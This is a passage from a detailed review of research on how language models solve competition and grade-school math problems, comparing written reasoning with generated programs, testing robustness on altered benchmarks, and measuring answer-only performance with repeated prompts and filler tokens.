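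Their breakdown of GPT-5 nano's errors on AIME also fits the hall problem. With one of the natural-language methods, 41.4% of the errors were arithmetic mistakes and 34.5% were faulty logic. With SymPy programs, 56.2% of the errors came from misinterpreting the problem and 31.3% from misusing the library. Programs removed most of the calculation errors, leaving formalisation as the main source of failure.

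The scores in this study should be treated with some caution. OlympiadBench has 674 problems, but every score that Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues report on it is a multiple of 0.8%, which suggests a test of 125 problems. In their study, gpt-oss-20b solved no more than 21.6% of AIME problems with code, although it solved nearly all of AIME 2025 in OpenAI's tests with tools. Something in their set-up, such as a limit on response length, probably lowered its score.

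Small samples affect the other breakdowns too. If AIME 2024's 30 problems were divided equally among the four subjects, seven or eight would be geometry, and each would be worth about 13 percentage points of the geometry score. Sixteen attempts at each problem reduce the effect of randomness in the model's answers but do not add geometry problems. OlymMATH's 100 problems would add about 25 if divided the same way.

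The full MATH test set would allow a much more precise comparison. It has 479 geometry problems, 474 in counting and probability, 540 in number theory and 1,187 in algebra, according to *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026). The margin of error on a score near 50% is about 4.5 points with 479 problems and about 18 points with 30.

### Enumeration as a substitute for insight

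Lin and Xu sorted problems by how far a standard algorithm could solve them, which may be more informative than sorting by subject. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 512 very difficult competition problems from 1, for abstract problems with little to compute, to 5, for problems that a textbook algorithm solves directly.

One study compared Qwen3 8B reasoning in text with a version trained to use Python, counting a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts was right. As expected, the Python version's lead was largest on the most algorithmic problems, rated 4 to 5. But it also led by about 9 points on the least algorithmic problems, rated 1 to 2.5.

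Some of that lead may come from the training, because the text-only model appears to have had none. Allowing 256 attempts also favors methods that occasionally succeed by luck. Still, the model's solutions show how code can help with abstract problems. In one, the model reasoned in words to turn a geometry problem into an equation, then used a loop to test every possible pair of whole numbers. In another, it tested a guess numerically on several cases before proving it.

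Models also use search where a known method would work. Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025), in *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, sorted programs by how they reached the answer. On the counting problem, a "conceptual" program would call a library function for the least common multiple of 2 and 3 and divide 300 by the result. The loop above would be "brute force". A program containing only the line `print(50)` would be "no logic", since the model gives the answer directly and Python only prints it.

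Al-Khalili and colleagues labeled 300 programs by hand and trained a simple classifier to label the rest. The classifier agreed with the human labels 81% of the time. On the harder elementary problems in ASDiv, 20% of GPT-4's programs were brute force. For the three models also tested on MATH500, the share of conceptual programs was half as large as on ASDiv, while brute-force and no-logic programs doubled. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 7B used brute-force and no-logic programs mainly for intermediate algebra, number theory and some of the algebra problems.

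These shortcuts often worked. The table shows the percentage of MATH500 programs of each kind that gave the right answer:

| Kind of program | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 7B | StarCoder2 15B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 56.5 | 48.6 | 10.0 |
| Brute force | 48.6 | 60.2 | 25.0 |
| No logic | 56.8 | 62.5 | 46.1 |

The rows do not compare the methods fairly, because each model chose which method to use on each problem. A model may print a bare answer mostly when the problem is easy for it. Al-Khalili and colleagues regard the no-logic programs as a sign of memorized answers, but GPT-4o mini often worked out the solution in comments first. Chen and colleagues had tried to suppress this habit, which amounts to chain of thought inside a program.

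The loop over 300 numbers checks every case, so it proves that the answer is 50. But a search for the smallest value of a formula usually checks only some of the possible inputs and could miss the true minimum. Contests such as AIME favor searches because only the final answer is graded.

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, used a language model to select 1,679 competition problems for which Python is useful but not enough by itself. They tested seven models on 1,000 of these problems, with and without Python. Average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with Python, and o4-mini gained the most, from 45.1% to 64.4%.

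For problems solved correctly, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues had GPT-5 judge which solution had fewer reasoning errors. It chose the solution without Python 52.4% of the time on average. The solutions with Python made fewer mistakes in algebra and arithmetic but more unjustified leaps and unsupported assumptions. The researchers call this "tool-induced myopia", meaning that the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute.

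The average effect is small and did not appear in every model. The judge preferred the Python solutions of Claude Opus 4 (58.6%) and, barely, those of o4-mini (50.9%), the two models whose accuracy improved the most. The researchers found the problem in 54.3% of the solutions they checked by hand, but they had chosen those that looked most suspicious.

GPT-4.1 was also told to treat the output of code only as a hint and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge rated these solutions better, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% GPT-4.1 scored without Python. These differences are too small to be conclusive, but they are consistent with searching having produced much of the gain from Python.

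### Geometry with diagrams

All the geometry problems so far were stated in words. Many others come with a diagram, which the model must also formalise. In *Learning Where Outcomes Change*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether code can describe the diagram. The code is a drawing program that specifies the points and lines of the figure. It does not calculate the answer, so this is not program-then-execute, but the test isolates the formalisation stage.

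They used MathVerse, a benchmark that presents each problem in five versions, from one with most of the information in the text to one with all of it in the diagram. Models received the diagram alone, code alone or both. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the code. Three open models also attempted the problems using only code that they had written themselves from the diagram. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five versions:

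| Model | Diagram | Gemini's code | Diagram and Gemini's code | Model's own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 8B | 45.5 | 47.0 | 63.9 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 49.4 | 51.2 | 60.6 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 79.9 | 46.8 | 85.4 | 35.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 92.6 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9 | 86.3 | 91.1 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3 | 89.1 | 93.0 | not tested |

Every model did best with both the diagram and the code. The code helped the weaker models most, adding 18.4 points for InternVL3.5 and only 0.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

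The open models did 11.7 to 16.6 points worse with their own code than with Gemini's. The diagram was hidden in both cases, so only the source of the code differed. Guo and colleagues conclude that writing reliable code is the main bottleneck. They acknowledge that the comparison cannot separate misreading the diagram from reading it correctly but translating it badly into code.

Using code is a separate difficulty. Qwen3.5 scored 79.9% with the diagram but only 46.8% with Gemini's code. Claude Opus 4.8 did nearly as well with that code as with the diagram, so the code contained most of the necessary information, and Qwen3.5 could not make good use of it.

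Guo and colleagues then tested Qwen3-VL 8B on nine geometry benchmarks. Its average accuracy was 67.95% when it answered in its usual way, but 49.26% when a prompt told it to describe the diagram in code first and then reason from that code. Accuracy rose to 69.55% after fine-tuning on 18,302 worked examples in this format, and to 76.04% after reinforcement learning.

The training also improved the drawings. On 100 problems, Gemini listed the visible facts in each diagram, and a judge checked how many of them the model's code captured. Training raised the share of programs that ran from 89% to 99%, and the share of facts captured from 55% to 80%. Most of the original failures were therefore programs that ran without error but drew an incomplete or incorrect figure.

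## Altered problems: new numbers, new wording and irrelevant details

A correct answer to a published problem is weak evidence of understanding, because the model's training data may have included that problem or a similar one. Researchers therefore change the numbers, names or wording, or add an irrelevant detail, while keeping the solution steps the same. In the ticket problem, the prices could become 7 and 9 dollars and the play could become a concert, and the same plan would still work.

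Altered problems also help to separate formalisation from execution, because if a program runs and prints a wrong answer, the error is not in the arithmetic. Programs had already proved far more accurate than reasoning in words or direct answers on the very large numbers in GSM-Hard, but that dataset changed only the numbers.

### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from the GSM8K test set into templates. Each template has variables for names and numbers, with conditions on them, for example that a division must give a whole number. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models with chain-of-thought prompts.

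Scores on the best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues consider this evidence of fragile reasoning, but each set has only 100 questions. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each question, the best and worst of 50 sets could differ by about 18 points by chance alone.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original 100 questions than they typically did on the altered ones. This is harder to explain by luck than the paper's other finding. The models may have seen some of the originals in training. Scores also fell more when only the numbers changed than when only the names did. The drop was negligible for some strong models, such as GPT-4o.

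*MathRobust-LV* (2025) criticizes this benchmark for changing several things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the cause of a drop in accuracy. The separate tests of names and numbers partly answer that objection, but they don't show whether a model that failed on new numbers set up the wrong calculation or made an arithmetic error. Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, sorted errors on such problems into these two kinds and found that models often got the arithmetic wrong. If so, having an interpreter do the arithmetic should remove much of the drop.

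### The same program with new numbers

Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026), in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, tested this prediction. They used 1,121 GSM8K questions together with 6,701 versions in which only the numbers differ. One correct program, with new values filled in, should solve a question and all its versions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

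| Model | Original, in words | Altered, in words | Original, by program | Altered, by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9 | 72.5 | 88.9 | 75.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.9 | 44.6 | 57.6 | 49.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.0 | 81.1 | 97.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 93.7 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 55.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.3 | 72.6 | 94.6 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 97.0 | 73.8 | 96.8 | 77.0 |

Every model solved more of the original questions in words than with programs, but every model except Qwen3 solved more of the altered ones with programs. Accuracy fell by 17 to 25 points on the altered questions when models worked in words, and by 8 to 20 points when they wrote programs. The drop with programs was still sizable even though Python did all the calculating. Programs were less useful on MATH, where four of the six models solved more of the altered problems in words.

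Many of the failed programs ran normally but printed a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues found two main causes, faulty logic and rounding mistakes. Rounding matters because changing a number can add a step. If 120 books go into boxes of 40, the division gives 3 boxes, but with 130 books it gives 3.25, and the solver has to round up to 4. When Zhou and colleagues rounded the answers automatically, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on altered questions rose from 69.2% to 76.0% in one of their tests, recovering almost half of the drop it had shown there. A model that forgets to round has misunderstood part of the question, but the altered question is also harder than the original, so the comparison is not quite fair. The templates in GSM-Symbolic avoid this issue by requiring whole-number results.

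Wrong reference answers also inflate the drops. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 8% of the altered GSM8K questions and 17% of the altered MATH problems have wrong reference answers, so a perfect solver would score only about 92% and 83%. If Llama 4 Maverick's programs lost credit on all the faulty GSM8K questions, removing those questions would raise its score from 83.5% to about 91% and halve the drop. Zhou and colleagues report that filtering them out had only a modest effect, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation.

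They also tested their non-reasoning models in a "Direct" condition, but it was almost certainly not answer-only. Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.6% on the original questions in that condition, whereas Sprague and colleagues measured 20.1% on GSM8K when the same model had to answer at once. The models probably wrote out their steps without being asked. That would also explain why their accuracy fell by about as much as with chain of thought (20.1 and 19.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B).

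Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on GSM8K programs to see whether training would close the gap. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B solved the original but failed at least one altered version for about 212 questions, down from 431. It also became less likely to fail an original and solve one of its altered versions. They conclude that models "learn to fail the same way". That is a little harsh, since the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose by about 5 points on both original and altered questions, which left the drop between them almost the same. The gain in consistency did not carry over to MATH or to answers in words.

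### Longer numbers and more steps

New numbers can make a problem harder to calculate without making it harder to understand. Liu and Ran (2026) varied these two kinds of difficulty separately in *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*. They generated arithmetic expressions with two to six operations, filled each one with three-, four-, five- and six-digit numbers in turn, and had a language model turn the expressions into word problems. This gave 2,000 problems, 100 for each combination of operation count and number length.

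Researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3 on the same questions, once to solve them in words and once to write programs in Lean, a language best known for checking mathematical proofs. Each extra digit in the numbers lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 7 points when it worked in words, but had no effect when it wrote programs. In a separate test on 500 problems with six-digit numbers, accuracy was 38.4% in words, 95.0% with Python and 94.6% with Lean, so the choice between Python and Lean hardly mattered.

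The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 86.5% to 44.0% accuracy with programs when the number of operations rose from two to four. The share of its programs that ran barely changed, from 98.3% to 96.3%, so the model was still writing valid Lean but combining the quantities in the wrong way. Extra operations add relationships that the model has to extract from the story, and an interpreter can't do this for it.

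Two features of the test favor programs. In the main experiment, the models had up to 384 tokens to write a program but only 256 to solve a problem in words, which is not much for multiplying several six-digit numbers. Liu and Ran also kept a question only if another model could reach the reference answer, and 95 of the 196 extra candidates with six operations passed. This check removes faulty questions but probably also many that are merely hard to interpret, so the test measures calculation more than reading.

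The result holds for larger models without fine-tuning, at least with their hidden reasoning turned off. On the hardest problems, with six operations on six-digit numbers, Qwen3.5 27B solved 21% in words and 92% with Lean, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76% and 94%.

### Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs

Programs lose their advantage when the numbers stay small. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a sample of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, each paired with its GSM8K original. The model solved both versions with chain of thought, with a single program as in PAL, and with step-by-step coding, a form of code-integrated reasoning.

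| Format | Original solved (%) | Altered solved (%) | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 97.9 | 96.6 | 18 | 5 |
| Single program | 97.2 | 95.5 | 31 | 14 |
| Step-by-step code | 96.4 | 95.0 | 25 | 11 |

The last two columns count pairs of original and altered problems. Kutakh says that a problem "broke" if the model solved the original but not the altered version. This happened in 1.8% of the pairs with chain of thought, 3.1% with a single program and 2.5% with step-by-step code. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points with all three methods, far less than the drops Zhou and colleagues measured on their altered GSM8K questions.

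The differences between formats may be due to chance. A chi-squared test, which checks whether the mix of outcomes differs between groups, gave p = 0.096, above the usual threshold of 0.05. That test treats the three groups as independent, but all three formats were tested on the same 1,000 pairs, as Kutakh acknowledges. A better test would use only the problems on which two formats disagree, and it might find a clearer difference.

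A second kind of dependence works in the opposite direction, because GSM-Symbolic has only 100 templates. The sample therefore contains about ten versions of each question, and a single awkward question can count many times. In the clearest example, Allan has 40 cannolis and twice as much corn. He buys 60 more cannolis and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", and the task is to find the total. All three formats nearly always solved the original. On its 11 altered versions, chain of thought failed twice, while the single program and step-by-step code each failed nine times.

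The question about Allan's shopping accounts for about 7 of the 13 extra breaks with single programs and for all 7 extra breaks with step-by-step code. Without it, the counts would be roughly 16 for chain of thought, 22 for single programs and 16 for step-by-step code. Kutakh's ranking of the formats therefore depends heavily on this one question.

The question is also ambiguous. Allan may have bought 40 fewer corns than the 60 cannolis he bought, or 40 fewer than the 100 he now owns. A program could contain either of these lines:

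```
corn_bought = 60 - 40
corn_bought = (40 + 60) - 40
```

The first leads to a total of 200 and the second to 240. Python runs whichever line the model writes. Kutakh suggests that chain of thought is more flexible in choosing a reading. The prompts may also matter. For the single-program format, Kutakh started the model's reply with the first line of a Python function, so the model had to begin coding immediately. With chain of thought, it could think about the sentence before calculating. A model that reasons before it writes a program could do the same.

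Seeing intermediate results did not help either. In another question, Mike has 5 pen pals and stops writing to 2. The other 3 each send him 2 letters a week of 5 pages each, he replies in kind, and he writes a page in 6 minutes, so he spends 3 hours a week writing 30 pages. Step-by-step code gave 6 hours on all eight copies of the original and was wrong on three of the eight altered versions, while the other two formats were always right. Kutakh thinks the model counted both the letters Mike sends and the letters he receives, a mistake that an intermediate result of 60 pages would not have revealed.

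Sometimes the benchmark's reference answer is wrong. In one problem, Pat's flower bed is 111 feet long, the flowers grow 12 inches wide, and Pat must leave 1.5 feet between plants. Pat already has 17 flowers and pays 6 dollars for each new one. All three formats gave about 162 dollars on every instance, but the reference answer is 342. Kutakh attributes the mismatch to the model's misunderstanding of the problem. However, the reference answer comes from dividing 111 by 1.5, which ignores the width of the flowers. On the sensible reading, each plant takes up a foot and the gaps between plants are 1.5 feet, so exactly 45 plants fit and Pat pays 168 dollars. The models' answer corresponds to 44 plants, which is one too few but much closer than the reference answer.

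The study covers one fairly small model, and GSM-Symbolic was public before that model's training data ended. Kutakh points out that having seen the questions might help a model most when it works in words. Still, on problems with grade-school numbers, Haiku 4.5 made few errors that an interpreter could fix.

### Irrelevant and missing details

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made a set called GSM-NoOp by adding statements to math problems that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

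When Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant statement to math problems, accuracy fell for every model they tested, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant statement, generally did not restore its accuracy. They conclude that models turn statements into operations without understanding them. The tests used chain of thought, so they don't compare answer formats, but a program could contain the same mistake. For a problem whose answer is 190, for example, it could subtract an irrelevant 5 and print 185.

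Li, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Plus*, did include programs. (This is a different group from the makers of Chain of Code.) They wrote eight variations of each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. One question is about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for 2 dollars each, so she earns 18 dollars. The eight variations were:

- new numbers of the same length, such as 20 eggs instead of 16
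- longer numbers, such as 1,600 eggs
- fractions or decimals in place of whole numbers
- an extra operation, such as two more eggs for a hair mask
- a reversed question, which gives the 18 dollars and asks for the price of an egg
- new wording with the same numbers
- a distractor, such as two eggs that go to a parrot and that a neighbor then replaces
- a missing fact, such as how many eggs the ducks lay

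People solved 96.8% of the original questions and 98.8% of the variations, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 85.6% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 73.6% to 61.2%.

*GSM-Plus* measures robustness by the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 25%. When the numbers in the problems were changed, the drop was 11.8% for MAmmoTH-Coder 13B, which writes programs, and 14.0% for Abel 13B, which works in words. When irrelevant details were added, the drops were 40.6% and 43.9% for the two program-writing models singled out in the paper, and 39.4% and 31.8% for two models working in words. In these comparisons, the program-writing models were slightly more robust to changed numbers but less robust to irrelevant details.

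These gaps are small, with one pair only 1.2 points apart on distractors. The models also differ in training data as well as format. The paper reports a drop of 16.1% for Abel 13B in a sentence about distractors and other changes, and 31.8% elsewhere, without explaining the difference.

A relative drop can also make the better solver look worse. CodeLlama 13B, which wrote programs, lost 39.7% of its accuracy, while LLaMA-2 13B, which worked in words, lost 34.8%. But CodeLlama still solved more of the altered questions (21.7% compared with 16.6%) because it started from a higher score.

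Li and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B several kinds of prompt on 120 questions and their 960 variations. Programs did worst on every kind of variation, including new numbers. Comparing prompts within the same model removes differences in training, and the small advantage of programs on new numbers did not appear in this test. The test was small, though, with 120 questions for each kind of change.

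Running a program does not resolve an ambiguous quantity or supply a missing fact, as two of the variations show. Models that wrote programs did significantly worse when whole numbers became fractions or decimals, although Python handles those easily. If Janet eats "1/4" for breakfast, that could mean a quarter of an egg or a quarter of all the eggs. When a problem lacked a necessary fact, the correct response was to point that out, but the open models tended to invent a solution, and their accuracy on these questions fell by nearly 100%. Pointing out a missing fact is especially awkward in a program, because the code needs a value for the number of eggs before it can compute anything.

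### When the usual method no longer applies

Simple rewording largely no longer hurts stronger models, even on harder material. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 436 problems from textbooks on the atmosphere and the environment. They made 1,730 versions with new numbers and 2,180 with new wording, and had models answer each by writing a Python function. None of the 16 model settings did significantly worse on either kind of altered problem than on the originals. They caution that familiarity with the originals may still have given the models an advantage.

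They also compared programs with a "direct" mode, in which the model reasoned in text and returned a number. This corresponds to chain of thought, not answer-only. For models that could write working code, accuracy in the two modes differed by at most about 3 points. Direct mode used about 1.5 times as many tokens, and on three difficult problems the model ran out of space before finishing. On problems that require repeated approximation, models in direct mode often stopped after one round, while code continued until the value settled.

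Ran and colleagues then wrote "trap" problems, which change one condition so that the usual method for the original problem no longer works and the solver needs a different calculation. Among traps whose original the model had solved, the failure rate ranged from 36% for the weakest of nine model settings to 3% for the strongest. Models did worst when the new condition took a standard approximation outside its valid range, solving 42% of these traps. In the clearest such case, seven of the nine settings gave the exact wrong value the researchers had predicted for a careless solver.

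The code in such cases correctly carries out the model's method. One ordinary problem concerned pollution drifting from a source on a completely overcast night. The standard method sorts weather into stability classes, and clear nights are usually stable because the ground cools quickly. Clouds slow the cooling, so an overcast night belongs in the neutral class. DeepSeek-V4-pro treated every night as stable, so the rest of its calculation used the wrong class.

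## How much models can solve with no written work

In most of the tests on altered problems, the model wrote words or code before it gave an answer. Under the no-CoT condition, it has to formalise the problem, plan a solution and carry it out inside the network before it produces the first token of the answer. Theoretical work shows a limit on how many steps a model can take in sequence this way, and experiments since late 2025 have measured how much recent models can solve under this condition.

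### Why depth limits a direct answer

Language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. To produce one token, the model runs the text so far through each layer once, in order, which is called a forward pass. A layer can do many calculations at the same time, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to wait for a later layer. To evaluate (2 + 3) × (4 + 5), a network could do both additions at once, but it would have to multiply afterwards. The number of layers is fixed, so a longer problem doesn't get more of them.

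*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) works out the consequences for two tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving sets of linear equations. The paper does all the arithmetic modulo a prime number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Modulo 7, for example, 5 × 4 is 6, because 20 leaves a remainder of 6. Every number then fits in a single token, so the difficulty comes from the chain of operations, not from long multiplication.

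Their negative result concerns transformers that answer directly, with a fixed number of layers and a width (the number of values stored for each token) that grows at most polynomially with the length of the expression. At some length, no such transformer can answer every expression correctly. The same holds for equations as the number of variables grows. The theorems assume that the network stores its internal numbers with limited precision, as real models do.

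The proof compares two classes of circuits. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only what TC⁰ circuits can, and these also have a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Evaluating an expression is at least as hard as every problem in NC¹, whose circuits may add a few layers each time the input doubles in length. Feng and colleagues assume that the two classes differ, which complexity theorists widely believed but nobody had proved.

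A transformer with only five layers, and a width that does not depend on the length of the expression, can solve the arithmetic task if it writes out its steps. Each step carries out one operation and copies the rest of the expression. Four layers are enough for the equations. Written steps help because every token goes back into the input, so the next forward pass can begin with the results of the last one. A network with L layers that writes T tokens can therefore do up to L × T layers of sequential computation. Written solutions to the hardest equation problems that Feng and colleagues used, which had five variables, took about 500 tokens, allowing a three-layer network up to 1,500 sequential layers.

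A program avoids the limit in a different way, because the interpreter does the sequential work. The model needs only enough layers to choose each token of the code, no matter how many times the code's loops run. Feng and colleagues did not study interpreters, but their argument extends naturally to this case.

They also trained small transformers on a million examples of each task. Three-layer models trained on written solutions were almost perfect. Models with three to five layers trained only on the answers mostly scored below 60%, and they did worse on larger problems, though adding layers usually helped. The models that wrote out steps also handled longer problems than they had trained on. For example, a three-layer model trained on expressions with up to 15 operations still did well on expressions with 16 to 18.

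This comparison slightly favors written steps, since a model learns far more from a worked solution than from a bare answer. The answer-only models may have failed because they never learned the method rather than because they had too few layers. The arithmetic problems had only four to six operations.

The theorems also describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they give no figure for any particular model. They don't explain why Codex did so badly on two-step problems when it answered directly. A large network has enough capacity for two steps, so Codex had probably not learned to use the first result in the second step without writing it down.

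### Greenblatt's two datasets

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, ran the experiments in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* in December 2025. Each prompt began with ten solved examples from the same dataset, formatted as earlier conversation turns in which the model had replied with only a number. The new problem followed, with an instruction to give only the number.

The first dataset contains 3,000 arithmetic expressions that a script generated in Python notation. Each has five to seven operations on whole numbers from −99 to 99. One of them is:

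```
(77 - -56) - (-65 - (((-35 * 23) // 30) * -68))
```

The symbol `//` divides and rounds down to a whole number. The innermost product is −805, and dividing it by 30 gives about −26.8, which rounds down to −27. Multiplying by −68 gives 1,836, subtracting that from −65 gives −1,901, and subtracting that from 133 (the value of the first bracket) gives 2,034. Five of the six operations have to be done in order, and only the first bracket can be worked out alongside the others. A solver that rounds −26.8 to −26 gets the wrong answer, 1,966.

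The question is already a program, which a Python interpreter evaluates to 2034, so a model that can use Python only has to copy it. The dataset therefore tests almost only execution. Claude Opus 4.5 got about 46% of the expressions right without any written work.

The second dataset has 907 fairly easy contest problems. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle-school students, about 250 from Hungarian high-school contests and about 40 from HMMT. Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of them without written work and 90.6% with up to 12,000 reasoning tokens. On the easier part of the set, it scored 97.6% with reasoning, so few of its failures without reasoning can be due to wrong reference answers.

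Greenblatt lists some of the problems and notes whether Opus 4.5 solved each one immediately when the prompt stated it five times. The model correctly found the number of ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, which is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. It failed on a problem about a soccer league in which eight teams play 40 games, with 2 points for a win and 1 for a tie. The top four teams have 15, 13, 12 and 11 points, one team is fifth, and three are tied for sixth. The question is how many points the fifth team has.

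Each game is worth 2 points, so there are 80 points in all. The top four teams have 51, which leaves 29 for the other four. The only split that fits the standings is 8 for the fifth team and 7 for each of the last three. No step is hard, but the model needs 80 and 51 before it can get 29, and it needs 29 before it can look for the split.

It also failed to count the three-digit numbers that are multiples of 11 and read the same backwards. A program can simply check all 900 candidates:

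```
count = 0
for n in range(100, 1000):
    if n % 11 == 0 and str(n) == str(n)[::-1]:
        count = count + 1
print(count)
```

The second condition compares the number with its reverse, and the program prints 8. Greenblatt did not test programs, so his results cover only the answer-only side of the comparison.

### Repeating the problem and adding filler

Greenblatt found that repeating the problem several times in the prompt raised these scores without any written work from the model. Adding filler tokens, which are meaningless text between the problem and the answer, also raised them. The filler was the numbers from 1 up to some limit.

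The table shows the percentage of problems solved. For the contest problems, the prompts stated the problem five times or included a count to 300. For the arithmetic, they stated the expression ten times or included a count to 100. Greenblatt used 600 of the 3,000 arithmetic expressions.

| Model | Contest, plain | Contest, repeated | Contest, filler | Arithmetic, plain | Arithmetic, repeated | Arithmetic, filler |
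|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.1 | 53.7 | 53.3 | 53.2 | 68.3 | 31.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 51.0 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.9 | 46.1 | 43.2 | 60.3 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6 | 35.8 | 32.7 | 16.2 | 15.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 29.1 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 19.1 | 18.4 | 15.0 | 14.3 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.5 | 16.9 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 10.3 |

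The stronger models' gains from extra text are too consistent to be chance. Greenblatt compared each model's results on the same problems with and without the extra text, and for Opus 4.5 the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was below one in a million on both datasets. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not improve. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude Opus 3, which went from 19.2% to 21.9% on the contest problems when the prompt repeated each problem.

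Repeating the problem was more reliable than adding filler. Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler, although filler helped the same model on the contest problems, and Greenblatt does not explain why. Adding more text soon stopped helping. Over all 3,000 expressions, Opus 4.5 scored 46.2% after one statement of the problem, 55.1% after two, and 59.9% after both five and 40.

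The kind of filler hardly mattered. On the contest problems, Opus 4.5 scored 51% with counting, 50% with rows of dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum.

A reader suggested that the extra text might only hint that the model was expected to answer correctly, without adding any computation. Greenblatt tested this with Opus 4.5 on the contest problems. Removing the sentence that explained the filler left the score at 50.4%, and calling the numbers "distractor tokens" left it at 51.1%. When the prompt described filler but contained none, the score was 45.8%, about the same as the no-filler baseline. The gain must therefore have come from the tokens themselves, though these tests don't show how the model uses them.

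Filler does not get around the limit on depth. A measure from Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* makes this concrete. The measure is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations, each combining two numbers, between the text the model reads and the text it writes. For a standard transformer, it is roughly

layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ length + 17),

where the length is the number of tokens in the context and each logarithm is rounded up. Take a hypothetical model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Its depth is 60 × (48 + 10 + 17) = 4,500. Another 1,000 tokens of filler raise that to 4,560, an increase of little more than 1%. A written intermediate result, by contrast, gives the model a whole new forward pass that starts from that result.

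So filler lets a model do more calculations in parallel but adds almost no room for sequential steps. It still helped on expressions as sequential as the one above, which suggests that Opus 4.5 had not been using its full depth on them.

The gains might all come from better arithmetic. Greenblatt notes that repeats and filler also helped on problems whose arithmetic a person would find trivial, but arithmetic could still have limited the model on those problems.

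### Telling memory from calculation

Greenblatt assembled his own contest problems because the well-known sets were useless for measuring what models can solve with no written work. Opus 4.5 answered 80 to 90% of the problems correctly this way on MATH and on past AIME and AMC papers, but 45% on Greenblatt's set, even though the well-known sets include much harder problems.

The more telling sign of memorization was that, on the older sets, the model solved hard problems as often as easy ones. Greenblatt had Opus 4.5, with reasoning, rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10. A model that works out its answers should fail more often as problems get harder, while one that recalls them need not, so the flat result is strong evidence of memorization. On the new set, the success rate fell smoothly as the ratings rose. This shows that the ratings track difficulty, so a poor rating scale can't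 explain the flat result on the older sets.

The test can detect widespread memorization, but not a modest amount. If Opus 4.5 remembered one answer in ten on the new set, its success rate would still fall with difficulty. Greenblatt thinks most of the 907 problems were in the model's training data, usually without the answer, and acknowledges that this may have affected the results. The HMMT problems were published after the model's training data ended, and he saw no large difference in success rate between the sources at the same difficulty. But with only about 40 HMMT problems, a difference of 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

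Memorization distorts answer-only scores more than scores from other methods, because a model can recall an answer without working through any steps. A program that only prints a memorized number is easy to spot, but a memorized direct answer looks the same as one the model worked out.

### Time horizons

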